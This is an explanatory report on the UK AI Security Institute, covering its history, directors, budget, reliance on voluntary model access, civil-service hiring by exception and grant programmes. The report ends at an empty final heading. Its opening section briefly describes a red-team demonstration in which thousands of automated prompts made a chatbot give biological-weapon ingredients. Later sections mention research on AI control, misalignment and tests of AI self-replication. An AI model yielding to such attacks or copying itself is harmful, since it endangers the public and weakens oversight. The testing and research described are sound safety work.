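# The UK AI Security Institute: its history, staff, grants and place in London

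## How a taskforce became a permanent institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and studies how to make them safer. It describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks these models pose, so that ministers can act on them. AISI works from an Edwardian government building on Parliament Square in London. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A new prime minister abolished that ministry, and it is not clear which department has taken AISI over.

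Its best-known work is pre-deployment testing, in which it tests a model before release if the developer grants access. AISI's red team, which plays the part of attackers, tries to make the model do what its safeguards should prevent. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a demonstration the team gave the reporter. Team members asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon, and when it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. Other staff work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on control, the problem of supervising systems that are not fully aligned.

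### From taskforce to institute, 2023

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's government set aside an initial £100 million in April 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI system trained on a very large body of data, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The taskforce was originally meant to support industry at least as much as safety. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written ministerial statement from that September, says the money was meant to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI. The taskforce was to strengthen British AI capability and find uses for the models in public services, as well as do safety research.

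Safety became the taskforce's priority within two months. Sunak told the New York Times that the institute grew out of a meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who said the pace of development had surprised even them. The meeting took place in May, a month after the government had committed the taskforce's funding, so it better explains the turn towards safety than the taskforce's creation.

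On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had co-written the State of AI report, an annual review of the field, since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as his first priority in the run-up to an international summit on AI safety that Britain would host in the autumn. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce.

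Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, which is unusual access for the head of a small unit. Ministers promised him the same delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. In practice he had less independence than that comparison implies. The taskforce was functionally part of DSIT, according to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The department's most senior civil servant remained the accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for public money, and the Treasury's ordinary spending controls applied.

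That report came out on 7 September 2023, the day the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers said the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. Little else changed. The budget stayed at £100 million, and Hogarth still reported to the same two people. Twelve days later, ministers still listed British AI capability and public-sector uses among the taskforce's jobs.

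At the Bletchley Park summit in November, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The government moved the safety research into the new body and left the taskforce's other two jobs with DSIT. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a paper DSIT published that month, gave AISI three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out foundational safety research, and to exchange information with other governments, companies and researchers. DSIT also stated that AISI would not be a regulator.

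The government also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. This turned a temporary taskforce into a standing body, with Hogarth still as chair and the institute still inside DSIT. It was permanent only in a limited sense, because it depended on a ministerial decision and a conditional promise of money, and Parliament had passed no law to establish it.

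### From safety to security, 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He timed the announcement for the Munich Security Conference. In it, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

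The government added a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, and planned closer work with defence and national security bodies. It also said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's stated remit, because at the launch in November 2023 Sunak's government had said it would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

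Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed, including harms AISI had earlier committed to examining. He said it was unclear whether the government had any other plan for them. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start.

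Neither man said who would now look at bias, so Birtwistle's objection stands on that point. On the rest of the remit, the later record favours Kyle. In 2026 AISI still listed alignment, control, AI's influence on people's views, and the resilience of society among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse. Several of these have little to do with security as Whitehall usually uses the word, and AISI was still studying the loss of human control under its new name. The larger change was in who the institute associated with, as the choice of the next director showed.

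### Directors, chairs and a missing ministry

Ollie Ilott, the founding director, was a career official. He came from the Prime Minister's private office in 2023 and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. In autumn 2025 he was promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer interpreted the appointment as cementing the institute's focus on national security.

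Beaumont stayed for less than a year. DSIT advertised for a permanent director in June 2026. *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for the post, describes leadership shared equally between the director, who handles policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer, who is in charge of the science. Together they run a body of about 200 people.

Henry de Zoete got the job in August. UK Tech News' *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he had long advised the government on AI and had played a key part in setting up the institute. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. According to his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he had been head of safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce and later deputy director of AISI's research unit.

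By the end of November both men were signing as directors. They wrote directly to the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he used the letter the next time he faced a parliamentary committee, so AISI's advice was reaching him whatever had happened to the formal reporting line by then. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he read out their conclusion that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, a belief they had said they held while "highly uncertain".

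By November 2026 it was hard to tell which department AISI formally belonged to. Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that he merged it with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, according to a Chinese report, Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). AISI may have moved there too. The Cabinet Office has since announced a senior appointment at the institute, which suggests that it did. But on 30 November, four months after DSIT's abolition, AISI's own website still described the institute as part of DSIT.

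The same reorganisation created a second unit, the AI Taskforce, in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Despite the similar name, its only connection with the 2023 taskforce is its leader. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that the government put Ilott in charge of it in August.

Jade Leung is now vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She had been AISI's chief technology officer and, since August 2025, also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would combine her new roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

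Hogarth is most probably still chair. He held the post in May 2026, when the New York Times interviewed him, and AISI's website listed him as chair in June. In September the Cabinet Office named Leung vice-chair without mentioning who the chair was. Nothing suggests that Hogarth has left, but no public source has confirmed since the summer's changes that he remains chair.

### Budget

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. That figure excludes its priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing power, which it shares with other users. The New York Times reported a total of £360 million in government backing, enough for about five and a half years at the current rate, but did not say which years this covers. The newspaper also reported that AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive about $10 million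 in 2026, which is about a ninth of AISI's annual budget.

On 23 October 2026, five days before its budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the sum as part of a package that also included £100 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats. The government has not said how many years the £120 million will cover, so the announcement shows that ministers want AISI to grow but gives little indication of how fast. The money would nearly triple AISI's budget if spent in a single year, but would increase it by a little under half, or £30 million a year, if spread over four.

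### What AISI cannot do

AISI has no regulatory power over the companies whose models it tests. It cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release or order a change if it finds something dangerous. Its access depends on promises the leading companies made in June 2023, before the institute existed, to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research.

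The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build the top models, although AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their methods only in general terms. Outsiders also have difficulty judging AISI's work because it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

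In November 2024 Kyle said the government would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, and would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which operates at some distance from ministers. No such law followed, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share models and depended on their goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. It is unclear whether ministers formally dropped the plan or never got round to introducing a bill. In June 2026 AISI was still recruiting its director through DSIT, as any unit inside a ministry would.

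### The interruption of September 2026

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became plain in autumn 2026, under pressure from a foreign government. In April, Anthropic had given AISI access to Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. No other government body outside the United States received it. When its successor, Mythos 5.1, arrived in September, Anthropic limited access to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

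An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Stan (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, and reported that a British official had confirmed the story. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Mythos in April seems inconsistent with that policy, unless American officials had already finished their review by then.

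The timing was awkward for the institute. De Zoete had been director for about a month, and the government had announced Leung's departure from her full-time posts the day before. Anthropic had also just released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI also tests models after release, but by then the public is already using them, and attackers may have found the same faults.

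On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the interval between the two press reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, as at least 32 days had passed since Kelly's first article on Mythos 5.1.

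Britain regained its access through diplomacy, and the legal position had not changed since August. American developers can again share unreleased models with AISI without displeasing their government, but they can still decline. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about the reversal. It is therefore unclear whether Washington still expects to examine each new model first and, if so, how long AISI would have to wait.

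## Hiring AI researchers into the civil service

A government can make little use of early access to a model if it employs nobody able to test it. When Hogarth took over the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher. The Frontier AI Taskforce named him in its first progress report as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD that April to take the job.

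Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, in October 2023, that its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Companies' pay for machine-learning researchers had risen sharply, and jobs at leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote, describing the mission as building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. He also promised researchers the resources they would find at a company, including computing power and deep access to models.

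While Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit told them they might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Irving agreed to join that December. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he joined partly because coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, and he thought governments had a large part to play in it.

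### Headcount and years of experience

Hogarth at first measured the team by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI. His third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), called this total the institute's core performance indicator and also gave a headcount. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave only the headcount.

| Date of report | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
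|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (starting point) | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| June 2026 | over 100 technical staff | not given |

Readers can learn little about a team from its total years of experience. Fifty years could mean five people with ten years each or 25 people with two. The reports did not define frontier experience or explain whether a professor who worked there part-time counted in full. When the total rose from 50 to 150, Hogarth said the research team's capacity had tripled, which is true only if every person's year of experience is worth the same.

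If the 168 years of experience in the February 2024 figures belonged to the 23 researchers, they would have averaged a little over seven years each, close to the eight that Irving had spent in machine learning. That would be an experienced team for a body eight months old. Its total experience was growing more slowly by then, having risen by 100 years in the seven weeks before the Bletchley summit but only 18 in the three months after it.

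Hogarth aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. By June 2026, when the AI Security Institute advertised for a director, technical staff made up at least half of its roughly 200 people. The later figure covers a slightly wider group, since "technical staff" includes engineers.

### Where the senior researchers came from

Two of the most important early recruits came from AI companies. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. She joined in October 2023 and became chief technology officer the following spring. Geoffrey Irving had co-led a team at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems, then led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than the people supervising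 them. He joined the institute as a research director and later became its chief scientist.

Three more came from universities. Yarin Gal, who runs a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director in September 2023 and kept his associate professorship. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was appointed research director to lead work on AI's effects on society (Wadham College, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024). His University of Oxford profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, lists both his chair and his AISI post. Academics who can keep their university jobs give up less by joining the government than people who leave companies, and AISI used this to recruit them.

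The final member of the early group was Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics and then founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence. She and Krueger had both left by February 2024. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy after six months, and Hogarth said AISI would find other ways to work with Chowdhury, partly so she could continue her other projects.

Of these six, only Summerfield may still hold a full research post. The AI Security Institute's *About* page listed him as research director in mid-2026, but that version predates that summer's leadership changes. Leung is vice-chair but gave up her full-time job in September. The institute's *Careers* page describes Irving as former chief scientist and Gal as former research director.

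### Appointment without open competition

British law requires departments to select civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, oversees this rule under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Section 12 of the Act allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* guidance lists ten categories of exemption, including temporary appointments, secondments (loans of staff from another employer) and highly specialist skills.

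A department can usually approve a temporary appointment of up to two years itself. It needs the Commission's permission first if the post is at Pay Band 2, the senior grade that most directors hold, or if the salary reaches that band's minimum. An engineer who manages nobody can therefore need permission because of salary alone.

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission about hiring AI researchers in 2024. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the people AISI wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued that AISI had to work quickly and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

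The Commission responded by piloting class approvals, which let a department get permission for several appointments before it has identified the people. AISI could hire a small number of people this way, within limits on the type of role and how it chose candidates. Candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on the people it appointed. Once the Commission was satisfied with the reporting, it increased DSIT's allowance of exceptions, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

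### Interviews, vetting and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still tests candidates when it is exempt from open competition. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, listed six possible stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. AISI has not said how long this takes, so it is unclear how close it comes to the one-week standard.

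The advert was public and anyone could apply but, unlike the director's advert, it did not commit the department to recruiting by fair and open competition. This suggests that AISI still fills some technical jobs by exception, although the omission could be a drafting error.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Vetting is a bigger obstacle for foreigners. Every recruit to the red team needs a criminal record check and the basic personnel check, and AISI strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level of clearance usually requires ten. A researcher arriving from California could therefore be hired but might have to wait years before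 doing some of the work.

In May 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit staff there, and said jobs would open soon. The 2026 advert instead offered posts in London or, where suitable, in government offices in six other British cities.

Most offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000. AISI reaches these figures by adding a large "technical allowance" to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at this level it is about £21,600 a year instead of the roughly £42,000 it would be on the full £145,000.

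By comparison, the director's job was advertised at £100,000 to £162,500, so some researchers can earn more than a new director. £100,000 is probably also the minimum for Pay Band 2. If so, staff on the top three of AISI's five advertised pay levels count as Pay Band 2 whatever their responsibilities.

### Fifteen appointments in 2025

The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of people whom departments appoint at Pay Band 2 or above under class approvals, or under similar approvals for named groups. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 lists 33 appointments across government, 15 of them by AISI. Seven of those 15 were engineers or managers of engineers. The others included the heads of testing and alignment, a senior research scientist and the chief information security officer.

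All 15 of AISI's appointments were temporary, for 24 months. The 18 people in other programmes were all on secondment, most of them lawyers on loan to the competition regulator, so AISI was the only body in the table using class approvals to hire temporary staff directly. The Commission counts a secondment as an exception even if the person won the place in an open competition.

The legal category is slightly odd for these appointments. In its note on AISI, the Commission justifies them by the need for highly specialised roles, but none was made under the exception for highly specialist skills. They were made instead under the exception for temporary appointments, which is based on urgency or short duration. That was easy to argue for a taskforce preparing a summit, but it is harder to argue for an institute that ministers had promised to fund, with conditions, for the rest of the decade,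 and that will presumably need software engineers throughout.

The table cannot show how much of AISI's hiring happens this way, because it leaves out people paid below the Pay Band 2 threshold, people the Commission approved individually, and anyone who won a job in open competition. The Commission also removes names it must keep confidential and people who accepted a post but never started. The table gives no salaries, former employers or numbers of applicants. Six of AISI's 15 entries have a notification date of 24 October, after the period had ended, so the dates are an imperfect guide to when people joined.

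### The argument over exceptions

The usual objection to appointments without competition is that ministers or managers can choose people they already know, while better candidates never hear of the job. This objection gained force in the summer of 2024, soon after Labour took office. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) says that interest in several recent appointments, and the importance of public trust in them, prompted an inquiry. It also notes that nothing bars former party workers or donors from becoming civil servants, which suggests that the concern was about political appointments rather than AI researchers.

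In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, DSIT said it had made 13 appointments by exception in July and three in August, and called this number typical. It said many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for AISI, on short-term appointments, with skills the civil service lacked, but it did not say how many.

In its review, the Commission found that departments across government had approved 550 exceptions in those two months, about half the number it would have expected. It found only two breaches, both minor record-keeping failures at the Foreign Office. It mainly criticised weak justifications. Some departments gave people the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner.

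This criticism applies awkwardly to AISI, since all 15 of its appointments in the 2025 table lasted two years. The review covered only appointments that departments could approve without the Commission, so it did not examine arrangements of that kind. The Commission itself had agreed to the terms for AISI's better-paid recruits.

The Commission defended its decision in January 2026. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, said it had helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles with judgement and flexibility. Leung said the process had let AISI compete for people sought after around the world. The interviews suggest that AISI selects its researchers carefully, and it plainly needs scarce skills. But the Commission was praising a pilot it had helped to design, and it gave no figures for the quality or speed of hiring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with bringing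 top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, but they link to the Commission's own article as their source.

Publication is the stronger part of the defence because anyone can look up the people AISI appointed at Pay Band 2 under the scheme and see what jobs they took, which would be impossible at a private laboratory. A fuller answer to the objection would include how many people applied for each post and how AISI found the person it chose. In its review, the Commission told departments to record how they found the person whenever they make such an appointment.

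### Who stays and who leaves

The two-year terms in the 2025 table will start to run out around April 2027, if people began work when the Commission received their names. Anyone who joined on similar terms at the start of the pilot in 2024 would have finished in 2026. AISI can ask to extend a term, which at this level needs the Commission's approval again. It can also use another exception to make some temporary staff permanent, or the person can apply for a permanent job in open competition. Most of the breaches the Commission normally finds involve extensions.

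AISI does not appear to have published its staff turnover or the share of temporary staff who stay on. The available evidence comes from the departures of prominent people, who may not be typical.

Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, moved to the Constellation Institute, an American safety non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Others stayed much longer, including Burnikell, who has been there since the first taskforce, though he was a career official, not a recruit from the AI industry.

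Irving's departure in 2026 was the most serious loss, because colleagues went with him. Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of AISI's Alignment Team joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn, to create Resolution, an alignment organisation first called Sequent. It is based in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London. Its founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and hope to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. They acknowledged that experienced researchers were already scarce and that their recruiting might worsen the shortage.

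In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons, and not leaving because of pay or bureaucracy. He said that AISI had been his favourite job and that working in government had in many ways become easier. He would stay on as an adviser and urged senior researchers to apply for his job. When he left DeepMind, he had expected to give up most technical work to advise on policy, but he now believed that independent organisations could do far more safety research than he had thought.

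A well-funded non-profit can appeal to the same sense of mission as AISI, and it can hire without asking the Civil Service Commission. This weakens Hogarth's original pitch, which assumed that AISI's rivals were companies with more money and a weaker claim to be serving the public. AISI can still offer influence over ministers and early access to AI companies' models when the companies agree.

In June 2026, AISI was looking for a new director and a chief research officer. In its *Chief Research Officer* advert, it asked for a significant body of original research in frontier AI and the ability to attract leading scientists and advise ministers. In the director's advert, it asked for someone who understood AI or could learn quickly, and who expected to stay for at least three years, though this expectation was not contractually binding.

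De Zoete filled the director's post, but AISI does not seem to have announced a chief research officer. Neither De Zoete nor his fellow director, Burnikell, has the research record that the advert required. With Irving gone and Leung no longer full-time, it is not publicly clear who leads the institute's science.

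## Paying for research outside the institute

AISI would lack some of the skills its subject needs even if it filled every post. Alignment research draws on mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and a professor of economics at Yale is unlikely to leave for a two-year civil service contract. AISI can pay such people to work on its problems while they keep their current jobs. *Our priority research areas* sorts AISI's research questions by academic discipline so that newcomers can go straight to their own field.

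OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also makes a case for research outside the AI companies. It argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a great deal of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of inquiry, including conceptual and theoretical work. It adds that independent teams can test ideas that do not fit any company's plans.

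AISI has run four funding programmes since 2024. All four are closed, and AISI had not announced a new one on its blog by 26 October 2026. The terms below come from AISI's own pages, except for the Challenge Fund's closing date, which comes from an official notice on Contracts Finder (2025).

| Programme | Open for applications | Size of award | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | 15 October to 26 November 2024 | up to £200,000 | UK researchers, with foreign partners allowed |
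| Evaluation bounties | 5 November to 14 December 2024 | usually £3,000 to £15,000 per successful task | individuals and organisations |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March to 1 August 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | universities and non-profits in any country |
| Alignment Project | 30 July to 10 September 2025 | usually £50,000 to £1 million | universities, non-profits and companies in any country |

### Three smaller programmes

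The systemic safety grants paid for research on what happens when organisations use AI in settings such as hospitals, courts and financial markets, where the danger may come from the setting as much as from the model. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* listed building a wider research community around these questions as one of its aims. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million and the whole fund at £8.5 million.

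AISI left most of the judging to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and in April 2025 AISI chose the final 20, under 7% of the applications. The £4 million would cover 20 grants at the maximum size.

The winners worked on subjects far from model testing. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how AI-made disinformation could cause public disorder during a security incident. Another, at Ulster University, studied the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. AISI announced these grants seven weeks after it changed its name to include the word "security", so it was still funding broad social research. The projects were due to last 12 months, but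 AISI's blog has no post devoted to their results. AISI does not appear to have opened a second phase, and it is unclear what happened to the other £4.5 million.

The evaluation bounties were closer to buying a product than funding research. AISI wanted new tests of what AI systems can do without supervision, such as copying themselves across the internet. It also wanted better "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and helps it recover from errors, because poor scaffolding can make a model look less capable than it is. A member of AISI's technical staff reviewed each idea. Applicants whose test designs passed received £2,000 for computing, and AISI expected to pay them £100 to £200 per hour of development for work that met its criteria. AISI extended the deadline by two weeks because interest was higher than expected. It did not give a total budget.

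The Challenge Fund was for research on AISI's priorities, including safeguards against misuse and human oversight of AI systems. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* gave its total as £5 million, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size. AISI said in *Grants* that it wanted the fund to bring it closer to academic researchers. It assigned each shortlisted team one of its experts as a "research sponsor", who spent about two weeks helping to improve the proposal. AISI does not appear to have published a list of the winners.

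### The Alignment Project

AISI used the same system of sponsors in the Alignment Project, a much larger fund that opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed. The Alignment Project pays for research on alignment and control. In a post introducing the project's research agenda, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated.

The fund began with over £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, UKRI, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were also founding partners. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined in February 2026, when new money raised the total to £27 million.

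Applicants first sent in an outline, which AISI's research sponsors judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says an application had to pass all five criteria. Shortlisted teams then worked with a sponsor for about three weeks on a full proposal and budget, which went to a separate panel. Sponsors could not sit on that panel, because AISI thought they might favour the teams they had helped.

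That rule applied only to the final stage. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI's own researchers judged the first stage and rejected about seven in eight applications. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%, close to that of the systemic safety grants, but nearly 60% of shortlisted applications were funded.

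The average award is harder to work out, because AISI has described the £27 million in two ways. In February 2026 it called this the total funding available. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that over £27 million had gone to over 60 projects in the first round. Both can be true if AISI committed the whole fund in that round, and OpenAI's statement that its money would pay for more projects in "the current round" supports this. In that case, the average award was about £450,000. The average in cash may have been lower, because AISI has not made clear whether the total includes computing credits.

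AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for paying grant recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, with a single advance payment in exceptional cases. This suits a university better than a new non-profit that has to pay salaries before the grant arrives. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business. Researchers own what they produce, but the project gets a free licence to use it.

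The largest group of funded projects that AISI has described in detail is theoretical. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are asking, among other things, whether designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets, which is not possible with people. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. The solutions their optimiser reaches should follow a known probability distribution, and they plan to test whether this lets them steer training away from misaligned ones.

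LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest during selection, but it does not appear to have explained how it handled Bengio's. Nothing suggests that board members voted on grants.

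These descriptions cover planned work. Most projects were due to last six months to two years, so few can have finished, and AISI has not announced any results.

The government's announcement of the winners, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round that summer. But by August AISI was saying it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. The departure of Irving and several colleagues may have contributed, since AISI's Alignment Team was supposed to advise grant recipients.

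### What the companies pay for

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million fund. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcements give no figures for Anthropic, Microsoft or AISI's own contribution.

OpenAI said its grant did not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, because full applications were due in October and OpenAI announced the grant the following February. The founding partners had more opportunity to influence selection, because AISI's guidance let each funder score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions and did not exclude companies. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or AWS did this, but AISI has not ruled it out.

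Contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic create a conflict of interest because AISI tests both companies' models and depends on them for early access. The conflict is limited because the contributions support outside researchers and do not pay for AISI's testing. AISI could reduce it further by publishing what each company gave and which applications, if any, the company scored.

### Where the money goes

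Most of the systemic safety grants went to UK organisations. Of the 20 projects, five have a London university or research institute listed first, including two at King's College London. Fourteen have a lead organisation elsewhere in the UK, three of them at Oxford. The last is led by Newton's Tree, a health technology company whose location is not in AISI's list. Two projects have partners in Canada or Australia. AISI did not publish the size of each grant, so London's share of the money could differ from its quarter of the projects.

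The Alignment Project spread its money more widely, with 60 winners from eight countries. The three projects AISI described are all led from North America. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two more projects at Stanford, one of them a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. The government did not break down the funding by country or city, so the announcements do not show how much went to London.

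A grant to Stanford can still help AISI recruit. All 101 shortlisted teams, including the 41 that received no money, spent weeks working with an AISI researcher, and AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor if they won. Both sides learn what the other is like to work with. AISI plainly had recruitment in mind, because it put an appeal for staff below the grant details on the fund's web page. It has not said how many applicants or grant holders it later hired. The grants could also make recruitment harder, since a researcher who can study alignment at a university with AISI's money has less reason to move to Whitehall.

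### The dispute over AISI as a funder

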